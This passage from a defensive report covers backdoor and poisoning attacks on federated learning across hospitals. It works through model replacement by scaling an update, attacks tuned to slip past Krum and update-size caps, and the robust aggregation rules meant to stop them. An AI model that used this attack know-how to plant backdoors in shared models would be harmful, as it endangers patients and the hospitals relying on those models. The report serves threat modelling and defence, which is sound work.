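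The natural trigger, a pacemaker, is also harder to plant because honest hospitals have patients with pacemakers too, and their correctly labeled images counteract the backdoor in every training round. No honest hospital has images with the attacker's private mark, so their training doesn't directly counteract a backdoor that uses it. A natural feature that is very rare outside hospital 7 would give an attacker the advantages of both kinds of trigger.

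A backdoor can fade as honest members continue training, because they change the parameters it depends on. This effect is called catastrophic forgetting. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) notes that it can gradually erase a backdoor when only one member attacks. A lone attacker also has to use more poisoned data, which makes detection easier. But hospital 7 takes part in every round, so it can renew the backdoor each time or insert it in the last round, after which nobody trains the model.

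### Replacing the model in a single round

The fastest way to plant a backdoor is to replace the whole shared model. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced this attack and demonstrated it on photographs and on predicting the next word in Reddit posts. It showed that any participant could replace the shared model with one that was just as accurate on the ordinary task but behaved as the attacker chose on a second task.

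With ten equal hospitals, the coordinator computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\Delta_k$$

Suppose the intruder at hospital 7 has taken the current shared model, added a backdoor by further training, and obtained a model $r$. The intruder wants $w_{t+1}$ to equal $r$. Solving for hospital 7's update gives

$$\Delta_7 = 10\,(r - w_t) - \sum_{k \neq 7}\Delta_k$$

The intruder does not know what the other nine hospitals will send. Towards the end of training, however, the shared model barely changes from round to round, so their updates are close to zero or nearly cancel out. The intruder can then ignore the last term and send $10\,(r - w_t)$, ten times the difference between the desired model and the current one. The division by ten in the average undoes the multiplication, and the result is

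$$w_{t+1} = r + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k \neq 7}\Delta_k$$

Suppose a parameter is 0.50 in the shared model and 0.53 in the intruder's. Hospital 7 sends ten times the difference, 10 × 0.03 = 0.30. In round 2, when training at each of the other nine hospitals still raises the parameter by 0.02, the new value is 0.50 + (0.30 + 0.18)/10 = 0.548, well past the target of 0.53. In round 50, when each of the nine adds only 0.001, the new value is 0.5309, close to the target. The same happens to every other parameter, so all ten hospitals in effect receive the intruder's model.

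When hospitals have unequal weights in the average, the factor is the inverse of the attacker's weight, according to *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023). In the network where one hospital has 60,000 of 150,000 X-rays and the coordinator weights by data size, an intruder at the large hospital needs a factor of 2.5, while one at a small hospital needs 15. If two of the ten equal hospitals attack together, each needs a factor of five. The paper's attackers use replacement to swap a model that has learned to withstand manipulated images for one that has not, rather than to plant a backdoor.

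Chen and colleagues, whose comparison of federated learning platforms found mostly plain averaging, object that multiplying updates noticeably harms ordinary accuracy. They conclude that an attacker who wants to stay hidden should never do it. The algebra shows how accuracy can suffer if intruders at two hospitals both multiply by ten without coordinating. The parameter moves twice as far as intended, to 0.56, producing a model that neither intruder has tested. A single attacker with a well-trained replacement avoids that problem.

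*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks* also considers replacement highly effective but less realistic than slow poisoning, because it assumes a more powerful attacker. In a hospital network, the extra requirements are modest. Whoever controls hospital 7's node can send any numbers and receives the shared model every round, so they can see when it has nearly stopped changing. The attack's main weakness is that an update of 0.30 stands out next to nine of 0.001 if the coordinator can see individual updates, and a cap on update size would block it. Under secure aggregation, the coordinator sees only the sum of the updates, not their individual sizes.

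### Backdoors in models that read medical images

Few researchers have tested poisoning on medical images with several hospitals, and the existing experiments are small. *Secure yet fragile* (Fime, Samiha and colleagues, 2026) simulated five hospitals that jointly trained a vision-language model, which matches images with text descriptions. The images came from three public collections: PathMNIST (bowel tissue in nine classes), OrganAMNIST (organs on CT scans in eleven classes) and TissueMNIST (kidney cells in eight classes). Each hospital had mostly images of one class, to imitate the differences between real hospitals. Training ran for 50 rounds.

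The study compared plain averaging with three variants. FedProx keeps each hospital's model close to the shared one during local training. FedBN lets each hospital keep its own values for some settings that adjust for local image characteristics. FedPer, a personalised method, lets each hospital keep its own final layer, which turns image features into a diagnosis.

The table gives accuracy on ordinary images before and after poisoning, then the share of trigger images on which the backdoor worked. The figures are percentages for the weakest of three attack settings.

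| Method | OrganAMNIST | PathMNIST | TissueMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 90.12 → 33.24; backdoor 70.78 | 84.74 → 18.69; backdoor 99.93 | 58.96 → 32.07; backdoor 100.00 |
| FedProx | 76.08 → 61.28; backdoor 50.20 | 75.45 → 76.00; backdoor 50.65 | 45.99 → 44.96; backdoor 99.84 |
| FedBN | 72.93 → 44.72; backdoor 49.85 | 72.88 → 39.53; backdoor 49.09 | 41.70 → 41.15; backdoor 99.55 |
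| FedPer | 40.84 → 40.62; backdoor 0.00 | 75.75 → 82.17; backdoor 9.40 | 45.96 → 32.07; backdoor 100.00 |

Neither the 99.93% nor the 100% under plain averaging shows a hidden backdoor. On bowel tissue, the model's accuracy drops from 84.74% to 18.69%, so it would fail any test before release. On TissueMNIST, accuracy is exactly 32.07% at all three attack settings, and the same under FedPer. That would happen if the model gave every image the same answer, because accuracy would then equal that class's share of the test images. If that answer was also the one the attacker wanted, the backdoor would appear to work on every image, with or without a trigger.

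The results for FedProx and FedBN on TissueMNIST are much closer to what a hospital should fear, because the backdoor worked more than 99% of the time while accuracy on ordinary images fell by about one percentage point or less. Even in these tests, though, the model classified fewer than half of the ordinary images correctly, so nobody would have used it in a clinic.

FedPer's 0% on OrganAMNIST is weak evidence that personalised models resist backdoors. Fime and colleagues froze the shared part of the model and, under FedPer, did not combine the final layers. By that description, the hospitals exchanged nothing that training had changed, so neither a backdoor nor anything useful could spread between them. FedPer's accuracy was 40.84%, less than half that of plain averaging. This explanation does not account for the 100% on TissueMNIST.

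Fime and colleagues do not state what the trigger was, how many of the five hospitals were malicious, or how much of their data was false. Even a single attacker would be 20% of the network, twice hospital 7's share. The experiment shows that a backdoor can enter a medical model through federated training, but its percentages can't be used to estimate how often a backdoor would succeed among ten hospitals.

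Most of the paper concerns an attack that needs no poisoning. A compromised hospital can use its copy of the model to work out which tiny changes to an image will produce a wrong answer. One such method cut accuracy on PathMNIST under plain averaging from 84.74% to 37.84%, using changes that the researchers' similarity measure rated imperceptible. To harm patients this way, the attacker must then alter their images, as it must with an artificial trigger.

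### Noise in a model that turns MRI into CT

Radiotherapy planners need CT scans because they show how strongly tissue absorbs radiation. A model that produces a synthetic CT from an MRI spares the patient a CT scan. Raggio, Bucher and colleagues tested what one poisoned centre could do to a brain model of this kind in *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* (2026). Four centres with 79 patients in total took part in each of 20 rounds, and a fifth, with 23 patients, was used only for testing.

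The researchers poisoned one centre at a time by blending random noise into its MRI and CT images. At the 10% level, noise made up a tenth of each image, and at 100% it replaced the image entirely. The centre then trained as usual, so this was data poisoning, and the attacker needed no knowledge of the model.

The errors are averages in Hounsfield units, a scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. Without poisoning, the error at the fifth centre was 107.1. The table shows the error there under plain averaging when each of the other centres was poisoned. The shares are calculated from the number of patients.

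| Poisoned centre | Patients | Share of training centres' patients | Error at 10% noise | At 50% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 19% | 110.9 | 121.6 | 192.3 |
| B | 14 | 18% | 103.5 | 117.3 | 222.8 |
| C | 21 | 27% | 119.0 | 180.4 | 623.7 |
| D | 29 | 37% | 120.5 | 207.0 | 787.0 |

Pure noise at centre D made the model useless. The average error was 787, most of the difference between the values for water and air, and the synthetic scans lost all anatomical structure. Centres A and B did much less damage, which Raggio and colleagues attribute to their smaller datasets. Dataset size cannot fully explain the results, though, because B has one patient fewer than A and caused a larger error at 100% noise.

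The 10% column matters more for a security plan. Raggio and colleagues point out that noise this weak may be impossible to distinguish from ordinary differences between scanners. At this level, poisoning centre D raised the error by 13.4 units, while poisoning centre B appeared to lower it by 3.6. The error varied by about 11 units from patient to patient, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Taking the median of the updates instead of the average prevented most of the damage at 100% noise but helped less consistently at 10%.

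They warn that such errors could pass into the calculation of radiation doses, because routine checks mainly assess whether the anatomy looks plausible. They did not calculate any doses, so the harm from an extra 13 units is unknown. An attacker who shifted all values in one direction, instead of adding random noise, might do more harm to dose calculations with the same average error.

This experiment is closer to practice than the one by Fime and colleagues, because three of the four training centres contributed non-public hospital data from the United States, Italy and Germany. Data for the fourth training centre and the test centre came from a public competition. The attack was a simulation, with one attacker at a time and very few patients. Raggio and colleagues caution that the results apply to small networks.

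### The case that poisoning is a minor risk

Shejwalkar and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google argued in 2021 that the research literature had greatly exaggerated the danger of poisoning attacks. They concluded that in networks of institutions, data poisoning has no effect, even with plain averaging, and model poisoning is not practical. Both conclusions concern attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy.

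They tested only the first conclusion. In their experiment, 50 institutions trained on data from their users, who could be patients or bank customers. A small percentage of the users supplied false data, either spread across all institutions or concentrated in a few. Accuracy hardly changed, because honest users or institutions far outnumbered the others.

With equal weights, one institution among 50 has 2% of the influence. Hospital 7 has 10%, and the poisoned centres in the MRI experiment had between 18% and 37% of the patients. These differences in share probably explain much of the gap between "no effect" in 2021 and a useless model in 2026, although the tasks and the kinds of false data also differed. Shejwalkar and colleagues' result is reassuring for a network like RACOON, with 38 university hospitals, if each has a similar weight, but it is weak evidence about the Cancer AI Alliance,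 which has four centres.

They relied on argument for the second conclusion. An attacker, they argued, would have to break into a large organisation and stay there for a long time, and such organisations have contracts and professionally maintained software. They contrasted this with ordinary data breaches, which they described as short-lived and as letting attackers steal information but not change the infrastructure.

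This description fits hospitals poorly. Ransomware attackers alter infrastructure by encrypting it, and US health care reported 460 ransomware attacks to the FBI in 2025. A contract deters the hospital's management but not an intruder. Some attacks also don't require long-term access, since model replacement needs only one well-chosen round. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves found that a single malicious update can prevent any further learning under plain averaging.

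Their argument about motive is more convincing. They noted that a team skilled enough to poison a model through phones could use the same access to steal passwords or demand a ransom. This is also true of hospitals, but the argument does not cover an insider with a grudge or someone who wants to harm a particular patient.

The larger gap in the 2021 paper is that it sets backdoors aside. According to its appendix, simple label flipping can insert a backdoor even in systems with state-of-the-art defences, although similar flipping does not affect overall accuracy even in systems with no defence. A hospital that cites the paper as evidence that it can ignore false labels therefore overlooks the attack it would find hardest to detect.

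### How much of the newer evidence applies to hospitals

In March 2026, Chen and colleagues published experiments with six backdoor attacks on a simulated network of 100 devices, of which the server chose ten at random in each round. Between 1% and 10% of the devices were malicious. They averaged each backdoor's success over the last tenth of the rounds, because a backdoor that works in the final round may have failed shortly before.

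Under these conditions the attacks became much less reliable, and adding more attackers did not always help. One attack on shopping records had a high success rate at one particular share of malicious devices, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same share. Chen and colleagues concluded that backdoors remain a real threat but that idealised tests substantially overstate it. They left out their results for attacks on general accuracy because these were incomplete.

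A good part of the improvement comes from choosing devices at random for each round. Because of this, an attacker would need 71 of the 100 devices, or 69 by an exact count, to be almost sure of getting four into a given round. A single malicious device takes part in five of 50 rounds on average, and honest devices can undo its work in the other 45. A network of ten hospitals doesn't use random selection, so Hospital 7 takes part in every round.

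| | Members | Influence of one attacker in a round | Rounds with that attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, institutions | 50 | 2% | All |
| Chen and colleagues | 100, with 10 in each round | About 10% | One in ten, on average |
| Fime and colleagues | 5 | About 20% | All |
| Raggio and colleagues | 4 | 18% to 37%, by patients | All |
| The ten hospitals | 10 | 10% | All |

None of the experiments matches the ten hospitals. An attacker there has more influence than in the 2021 test of institutions but less than in either medical study, and is present far more often than in the test of devices.

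The effect of differences between members' data carries over to hospitals. So does Chen and colleagues' demand that researchers report a backdoor's success together with its stability and how much it reduces ordinary accuracy. Such reporting would have kept anyone from treating the 100% result on TissueMNIST as a successful hidden attack.

Several attacks on image and text models still succeeded often under the realistic conditions, so models trained on chest X-rays may also be vulnerable. On Texas100, a dataset of hospital discharge records, most of the attacks did poorly, but one that relies on rare inputs remained consistently effective. Learning from rare patients is a main reason for hospitals to train together, but few other hospitals have data on these patients that could correct false data from a compromised hospital.

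This evidence supports rating the impact of poisoning as high in the ten hospitals' threat model. It is little help in estimating the likelihood, because every attacker in these experiments was a researcher who had decided to attack. The 2021 and 2026 critics are right that a high success rate in a laboratory does not show how probable harm is.

Planners can find out for certain how their own platform combines updates. Chen and colleagues' comparison of 14 platforms and simulators lists only federated averaging for five of them, and lists protection against poisoning for three, which are IBM's platform, Alibaba's FedScope and Flower. The comparison did not include NVIDIA FLARE and Kaapana, which the Nordic-Baltic network and RACOON use, so members of those networks would have to check for themselves. A project may also not use the protection its platform offers. Raggio and colleagues built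 their MRI experiment on Flower, but the original version of their model combined the updates by averaging, as most of the platforms do.

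## Limiting how much one hospital can change the model

Each of the ten hospitals is supposed to have a tenth of the influence, but plain averaging does not enforce this. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single participant can set any weighted average to whatever value it chooses. Their proof uses the same algebra as model replacement. Changing the weights doesn't help unless the dishonest hospital's weight is zero, and the coordinator does not know which hospital is dishonest.

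Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of a few abnormal updates. Researchers call a participant that may send arbitrary updates "Byzantine". All the rules below require the coordinator to see or check individual updates, so they conflict with secure aggregation.

Suppose that for one parameter, nine honest hospitals send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, while hospital 7 sends −9. In the last column, a second hospital that would have sent 1.0 also sends −9.

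| Rule | One hospital sends −9 | Two hospitals send −9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Size cap of 2, then average | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Median | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Trimmed mean, one value off each end | 0.98 | −0.28 |
| Krum, planned for one attacker | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multi-Krum, planned for one attacker, keeping five | About 1 | About 1 |

### A cap on the size of each update

The coordinator measures the length of each update, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and shrinks any update that is longer than a limit $M$:

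$$\Delta_k \leftarrow \frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\ \lVert\Delta_k\rVert / M)}$$

The update keeps its direction. With a limit of 2, hospital 7's −9 becomes −2, and the average is 0.70.

A cap prevents model replacement in a single round. In the earlier example, the intruder sent 0.30 to move a parameter from 0.50 to 0.53. If the limit for that parameter is 0.02, hospital 7 can move the shared value by only 0.002 per round. But it takes part in all 50 rounds, so unless the other hospitals' updates offset the change, the parameter reaches 0.53 after 15 rounds and could move by 0.10 in total.

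In practice, the limit applies to the length of the whole update, so an attacker can make larger changes to a few parameters. Suppose an honest update changes a million parameters by 0.02 each, giving it a length of 20. An attacker can send an update of the same length that changes only 100 parameters, by 2 each, and the average then moves each of them by 0.2. One published attack, Neurotoxin, concentrates its changes on parameters that honest members rarely alter, so that the backdoor lasts.

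The limit also has to fall during training. If the length of honest updates shrinks from 0.02 to 0.001, a fixed limit of 0.02 lets the attacker have 20 times an honest hospital's influence in the last round. The coordinator could set each round's limit to the median length of the ten updates. This limit falls as honest updates get shorter, but it shrinks the longest updates even when nobody is attacking.

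Centred clipping is a variation that limits how far each update can be from the previous round's combined update. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK* that it uses this history to resist attackers who coordinate small changes over many rounds.

### The median and the trimmed mean

Both rules treat each parameter separately. For the median, the coordinator sorts the ten values and averages the middle two. For the trimmed mean, it removes a fixed number of values from each end and averages the rest. According to *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), Yin and colleagues showed in 2018 that the statistical accuracy of both rules under attack is close to the best possible.

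Trimming one value from each end removes −9 and 1.2, and the other eight average 0.975. If hospital 7 had honestly sent 1.0, the trimmed average would have been 1.0, so the attack shifted the parameter by 0.025. Sending 0.8 would have had the same effect as sending −9, so an attacker has no reason to send a conspicuous value. The attacker can also repeat this small shift for every parameter in every round.

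The trimmed mean fails if the planners expect too few attackers. If two hospitals send −9 and only one value is trimmed from each end, one −9 remains and the result is −0.28. Trimming two from each end brings the result back to 0.95, but discards four of the ten values even when all ten hospitals are honest. Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues (2025) point out in *FLAegis* that the trimmed mean and Krum both require knowing the number of attackers in advance, which is hard in practice. The median works without this number and withstands up to four dishonest hospitals out of ten, although with four sending −9 the result is the average of the two lowest honest values.

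### Krum and Multi-Krum

Blanchard and colleagues' own rule, Krum, compares whole updates. For $K$ hospitals and $m$ expected attackers, the coordinator computes the squared distance from each update to every other and adds up the $K-m-2$ smallest. This sum is the update's score. The update with the lowest score becomes the change to the shared model, and the coordinator discards the rest. (Most papers write $n$ for $K$ and $f$ for $m$.)

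With ten hospitals and one expected attacker, each hospital's score is based on the seven updates nearest its own. In the example, a hospital that sends 1.0 scores 0.08, the one that sends 1.2 scores 0.32, and hospital 7 scores about 694.

Krum compares each update with only its nearest neighbours, which prevents a trick by two colluding hospitals. Suppose eight honest values average 1, one attacker sends −80 and its accomplice sends −8. The average of all ten is then −8. Because the average always has the smallest total squared distance to a set of points, a rule that counted all distances would choose the accomplice's value. Krum, when set to tolerate two attackers, counts only the six nearest values. Every honest hospital has seven honest neighbours, so the attackers cannot raise its total distance by sending extreme values.

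Krum's guarantee requires $K > 2m + 2$, so ten hospitals can plan for at most three attackers. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a small change to Krum that raises this limit to four.

The guarantee also assumes that honest updates scatter randomly around the same true gradient, and that the scatter is small. In a group of ten hospitals, Blanchard and colleagues' formula requires the typical distance from an honest update to the true gradient to be less than about 21% of the gradient's length if one hospital is an attacker, and 11% if three are. Towards the end of training, the gradient shrinks towards zero but the scatter does not, so the guarantee no longer holds in the rounds when model replacement works best.

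Krum also wastes training, because it discards the updates from nine of ten hospitals in each round. If an attacker crafts the update with the lowest score, that update is the entire change to the model that round. The Fang attack does this by adjusting a false update until Krum would select it.

Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates. In a cautious version, the coordinator selects one update with Krum, sets it aside and repeats the procedure on the others, while requiring that the updates left over still satisfy Krum's condition. If it keeps $c$ updates, then

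$$K - c > 2m + 2$$

Other implementations simply drop as many updates as there are expected attackers.

| Attackers planned for | Updates kept under the cautious condition | Updates kept if the coordinator drops only $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 3 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

A plan that specifies "Multi-Krum for three attackers" could mean that the network uses updates from one hospital per round or from seven, so the plan should also state how many updates the network keeps.

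### Comparison with a trusted reference

The rules so far assume that most hospitals are honest. FLTrust instead relies on a small, clean dataset on the coordinator's server. In each round, the coordinator trains on this dataset to produce its own update, $\Delta_0$. It then gives each hospital a trust score equal to the cosine of the angle between the hospital's update and $\Delta_0$, or zero if the cosine is negative. It rescales every hospital's update to the length of $\Delta_0$ and averages them, weighted by trust score.

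Suppose there are only two parameters and the coordinator's update is (1, 0).

| Sender | Update | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hospital | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 |
| Crude attacker | (−9, 0) | 0 |
| Careful attacker | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 |
| Honest hospital with unusual patients | (0, 1) | 0 |

The crude attacker has no influence, however large its update. The careful attacker gets the same trust as the ordinary hospital and cancels that hospital's change to the second parameter. The hospital with unusual patients also has no influence, because the reference data contained no cases like its own.

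Suitable reference data are hard for a hospital network to find. If the ten hospitals donate X-rays to the coordinator, they create a small version of the central database that federated learning was meant to avoid. Public images don't have this problem, but very few of them show children. Anyone who alters the reference set can control which hospitals the coordinator trusts, so the set needs the same protection as the checkpoints.

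A few trusted members could serve as the reference instead, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues proposed in *EnCAgg* (2026). Their method groups similar updates and keeps those close to the updates of at least two members known to be honest. This handles attackers who behave well in some rounds and badly in others. But hospitals can't easily meet the requirement for members known to be honest, because a hospital may not know that it has an intruder in its systems.

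### Caps on a hospital's weight

If the coordinator weights updates by data size, it can cap the weight of any one hospital. In the version of the network where one hospital has 60,000 of the 150,000 X-rays, or 40%, a cap of 20% halves that hospital's influence. The cap also limits what a hospital can gain by inventing records. It does not stop model replacement on its own, because an intruder at the large hospital would multiply the update by 5 instead of 2.5. The network also needs a cap on update size or a filter.

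Equal weights are the strictest cap, and they can reduce accuracy. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured this on three public medical datasets, divided by the hospitals or regions that the records came from. With plain averaging and no attack, weighting by data size rather than equally improved the average result by 3.4 points for detecting heart disease (four hospitals), 0.6 points for predicting breast cancer survival (six regions) and 5.2 points for classifying skin lesions (six centres).

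Combining such weights with a median is dangerous. A weighted median is the value at which the hospitals, sorted by their values, reach half of the total weight. In the skin lesion data, one centre has 53.4% of the training images, so the weighted median is always that centre's value. The other five centres have practically no influence on the shared model, even when everyone is honest. When Malkani made the largest centre the attacker, accuracy fell to about 12%, close to guessing.

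No hospital in the 150,000-image network has a majority of the images, but the large hospital and any two small ones together hold 53%. An attacker who controlled those three could control a weighted median, whereas an ordinary median of ten hospitals withstands four compromised hospitals.

Malkani recommends counting hospitals equally when filtering updates, then weighting the remaining updates by data size. This matters even when no hospital has half of the patients. In the breast cancer data, the largest region has 28.6% of the patients. When centred clipping weighted updates by data size, an attack from that region did 14.1 points of damage, up from 8.7 without the weighting.

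### When an honest hospital looks abnormal

Suppose hospital 7 is honest and treats mostly children, and its X-rays push the parameter to −1 while the other nine hospitals stay near 1. Plain averaging gives 0.80, so the children's X-rays have some effect. The median gives 1.00 and the trimmed mean 0.98, about the same as if hospital 7 had sent the attacker's −9. Krum would never choose hospital 7's update. A second children's hospital would not change this, because Krum scores each update by its distance from its seven nearest neighbours, and six of those would still be far away.

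A size cap of 2 would leave the −1 unchanged and give 0.80. It would do the same for an attacker who sends −1. No rule based only on the numbers can treat the honest hospital and the attacker differently, which is the central difficulty of robust aggregation in medicine. A filter is most likely to remove updates that reflect rare patients, the very patients for whom the hospitals formed the network. Updates from a hospital with a different scanner have the same problem.

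Malkani's results show that this happens with real records, though not always to the expected hospital. In the heart disease data, the smallest hospital, in Switzerland, contributed 30 of 486 training patients. Its updates were the most distant from the others, so the robust rules with equal weights gave it only 49% to 66% of its normal influence, and the weighted median gave it none.

In the skin lesion data, the largest centre was the outlier, and the median cut its influence by about half. There was no attack, but Multi-Krum, set to drop one of six updates, completely excluded a different centre. That centre had 1,807 images, almost a tenth of the total. In the breast cancer data, Krum chose the smallest region, with 40 patients, at 4.4 times its normal share. The score for ranking patients by survival fell from 82.0 to 69.0, on a scale where guessing gives 50.

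The median and similar rules consistently gave less weight to hospitals whose updates were far from the others, whatever the hospitals' size. A network therefore can't predict from patient numbers alone which hospitals will lose influence.

One possible remedy is to compare hospitals only with similar ones, but a group of three children's hospitals can outvote only one dishonest member. Another is to give more weight to hospitals that the model serves badly. *FUSE* (2026) aims to preserve this extra weight while screening out false updates, using a trusted reference and a limit on how many updates the coordinator may reject. The limit is useful because it caps how many honest hospitals the filter can exclude. The extra weight is riskier, since a dishonest hospital could exaggerate how badly the model performs on its patients. The coordinator can also hold an abnormal update for a person to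 review instead of discarding it.

### Limits that apply to every rule

No rule can give a meaningful guarantee once half the members are dishonest. If five hospitals send one kind of update and five send another, the coordinator cannot tell which five to believe.

Differences between honest hospitals lower the limit further. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, measure these differences with two numbers, $G$ and $B$. Let $g_k$ be the gradient at honest hospital $k$ and $\bar g$ the average over all honest hospitals. The condition is

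$$\text{average of } \lVert g_k - \bar g\rVert^2 \ \le\ G^2 + B^2\,\lVert \bar g\rVert^2$$

$G$ covers disagreement that remains even when the average gradient is zero, and $B$ covers disagreement that grows with the gradient. A rule can then guarantee a result only if the dishonest share satisfies

$$\frac{m}{K} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

and even then, in the worst case, the model's error exceeds the best achievable by at least

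$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{m}{K-(2+B^2)\,m}\cdot G^2$$

where $\mu$ describes how steeply the error rises around the best model. The proof constructs two situations in which the coordinator receives identical information but different hospitals are honest. Whatever model it chooses is wrong in at least one of them.

The table applies the formulas to ten hospitals. The last three columns give the middle factor of the error, which multiplies $G^2$.

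| $B^2$ | Most dishonest hospitals tolerated | Factor with one | With two | With three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

These figures show why planners shouldn't promise protection against four dishonest hospitals merely because four is less than half. They also show that adding a second attacker does more damage than adding the first. They aren't forecasts for the pneumonia model, because the lower bound applies to simple error functions with a single lowest point, unlike those of neural networks, and nobody has measured $B$ for the ten hospitals.

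For small networks, the first limit is the number of members each rule requires. Bulyan, which combines Krum with trimming, needs at least $4m+3$ members to withstand $m$ attackers. The table gives the largest number of attackers each rule can withstand if the hospitals are similar.

| Network | Median | Krum | Bulyan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer AI Alliance, 4 centers | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The ten hospitals | 4 | 3 | 1 |
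| RACOON, 38 hospitals | 18 | 17 | 8 |

With four cancer centers, trimming the highest and lowest values leaves two, and their average is the median. The centers therefore have fewer distinct options than there are published rules.

### What held up in the FLPoison benchmark

Researchers usually test a new defence against a few attacks of their own choosing. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, FLPoison, and ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They tested both with similar data for all members and with a different mixture of classes for each member. They also used two training methods, for a total of 2,040 combinations.

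The results on photographs are closer to the ten hospitals' situation because four of the 20 members were malicious, the same share as two hospitals in ten. The table shows results for the training method in which members train for several passes before sending an update. Each cell gives two percentages, the first for members with similar data and the second for members with different data. Accuracy is averaged over eight attacks with falsified updates, and attack success is averaged over seven attacks that aim for particular errors, mostly backdoors.

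| Rule | Accuracy under falsified updates | Success of targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 63.5; 56.8 | 41.6; 55.8 |
| Size cap | 64.9; 67.6 | 53.2; 58.3 |
| Median | 71.7; 71.0 | 51.6; 59.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 64.1; 64.3 | 54.0; 61.7 |
| Krum | 73.7; 57.5 | 7.9; 10.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 73.6; 71.5 | 8.3; 8.2 |
| FLTrust | 72.7; 70.8 | 45.7; 45.1 |
| DnC | 76.5; 75.4 | 9.8; 17.7 |
| FLAME | 75.3; 68.0 | 21.4; 20.3 |

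DnC finds the direction in which the updates differ most and removes those that lie furthest along it. FLAME groups updates by direction, caps their size and adds noise.

The median preserved accuracy well, but backdoor attacks succeeded slightly more often with it than with plain averaging. The size cap and the trimmed mean did no better against backdoors. A network that adopts the median to resist poisoning is therefore protected mainly against attacks that lower accuracy, which it would notice anyway.

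Multi-Krum stopped most backdoors. In the targeted attacks where members' data differed, the model's ordinary accuracy was 71.9% with Multi-Krum, compared with 69.5% under plain averaging. Krum, which keeps only one update, reached 55.2%. Ignoring 19 of 20 members when their data differed lowered accuracy by roughly 14 points relative to plain averaging.

The ranking changed when attackers were nearly a majority, with 24 of 50 members malicious in the digits test. With different data and the same training method, Multi-Krum's accuracy under falsified updates was 47.0%, below the 56.5% of plain averaging, and targeted attacks against Multi-Krum succeeded 54.6% of the time. FLTrust kept 90.8% accuracy, and targeted attacks against it succeeded 13.8% of the time. FLTrust doesn't depend on an honest majority, but in the benchmark it had reference data with the same distribution as the members'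 data, which a hospital network would struggle to collect.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that almost no robust defence is available when members' data differ. That seems too pessimistic for a network with one or two attackers in ten, given the results for Multi-Krum and DnC on photographs. But the benchmark may overstate how well all the defences work, because its members differ in how many images of each class they have, not in how the images look. Differences in appearance may be the most important kind for hospitals with different scanners, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that research has neglected them.

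### Results on hospital data

Malkani's experiments include the realistic differences that FLPoison lacks. When a large hospital turns malicious and a filter removes its updates, accuracy falls partly because the network has lost that hospital's honest data. Most studies combine this loss with the damage from the attack itself. Malkani measured it separately by repeating each training run without the hospital and without an attack.

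The table shows this for the skin lesion model when the centre with 53.4% of the images attacks. Accuracy is averaged across lesion types so that rare types count equally.

| Rule | Accuracy with everyone honest | Change when the centre is absent | Further change from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, equal weights | 49.6 | −10.6 | −8.5 |
| Median | 44.3 | −7.5 | −3.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 46.5 | −9.1 | −2.3 |
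| Multi-Krum | 48.0 | −13.5 | +2.0 |
| Centred clipping | 49.4 | −10.4 | −2.9 |
| Weighted median | 48.9 | −11.4 | −25.1 |

With equal weights, the robust rules prevented most of the loss they could have prevented, and the remaining loss came from the missing data. Multi-Krum even performed slightly better under attack, because it dropped the attacker instead of the centre it otherwise excluded. If hospital 7, which has a large children's ward, were compromised, even a perfect filter would leave the network with only 200 X-rays of children.

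Malkani judged centred clipping with equal weights the best compromise because it barely reduced performance when every participant was honest. But the study did not test backdoors, and it used only simple models with at most one trainable layer. In FLPoison's tests on photographs, where data differed between participants, targeted attacks succeeded 53.9% of the time under centred clipping, almost as often as under plain averaging.

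The median did worse than plain averaging against a subtle attack on the heart disease model. The attacker sent values one standard deviation from the honest average, well within the normal range. The result for the worst-served honest hospital fell by 9.5 points under the median but hardly changed under plain averaging. The median depends on the order of the values, so with few hospitals a small, well-placed change can shift it more than it would shift an average.

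In the MRI experiment by Raggio and colleagues, using the median instead of plain averaging raised the error at the fifth centre by only 1.5 units, to 108.6, when there was no attack. With pure noise at centre D, the fifth centre's error was 130.6 under the median and 787.0 under the average, but the error at centre C was still about 30 units above normal under the median. When centre A's data contained 10% noise, the error at centre D was higher under the median (75.6) than under the average (70.5). The researchers could not try Krum because four centres are too few.

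### Choosing a rule and testing it

The evidence doesn't favour one rule for all hospital networks. If the hospitals have similar patients and scanners, Multi-Krum is a sensible first candidate, since it did well against backdoors. A network built around rare patients should start with a size cap or centred clipping, which keep unusual hospitals in the model, and accept that it must rely more on tests for backdoors before release. In both cases the planners should compare the candidate with plain averaging on their own data:

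1. Take the number of attackers from the threat model and work out how many updates they could falsify. If hospitals 3 and 4 share a login system, the ten hospitals should plan for at least two false updates.

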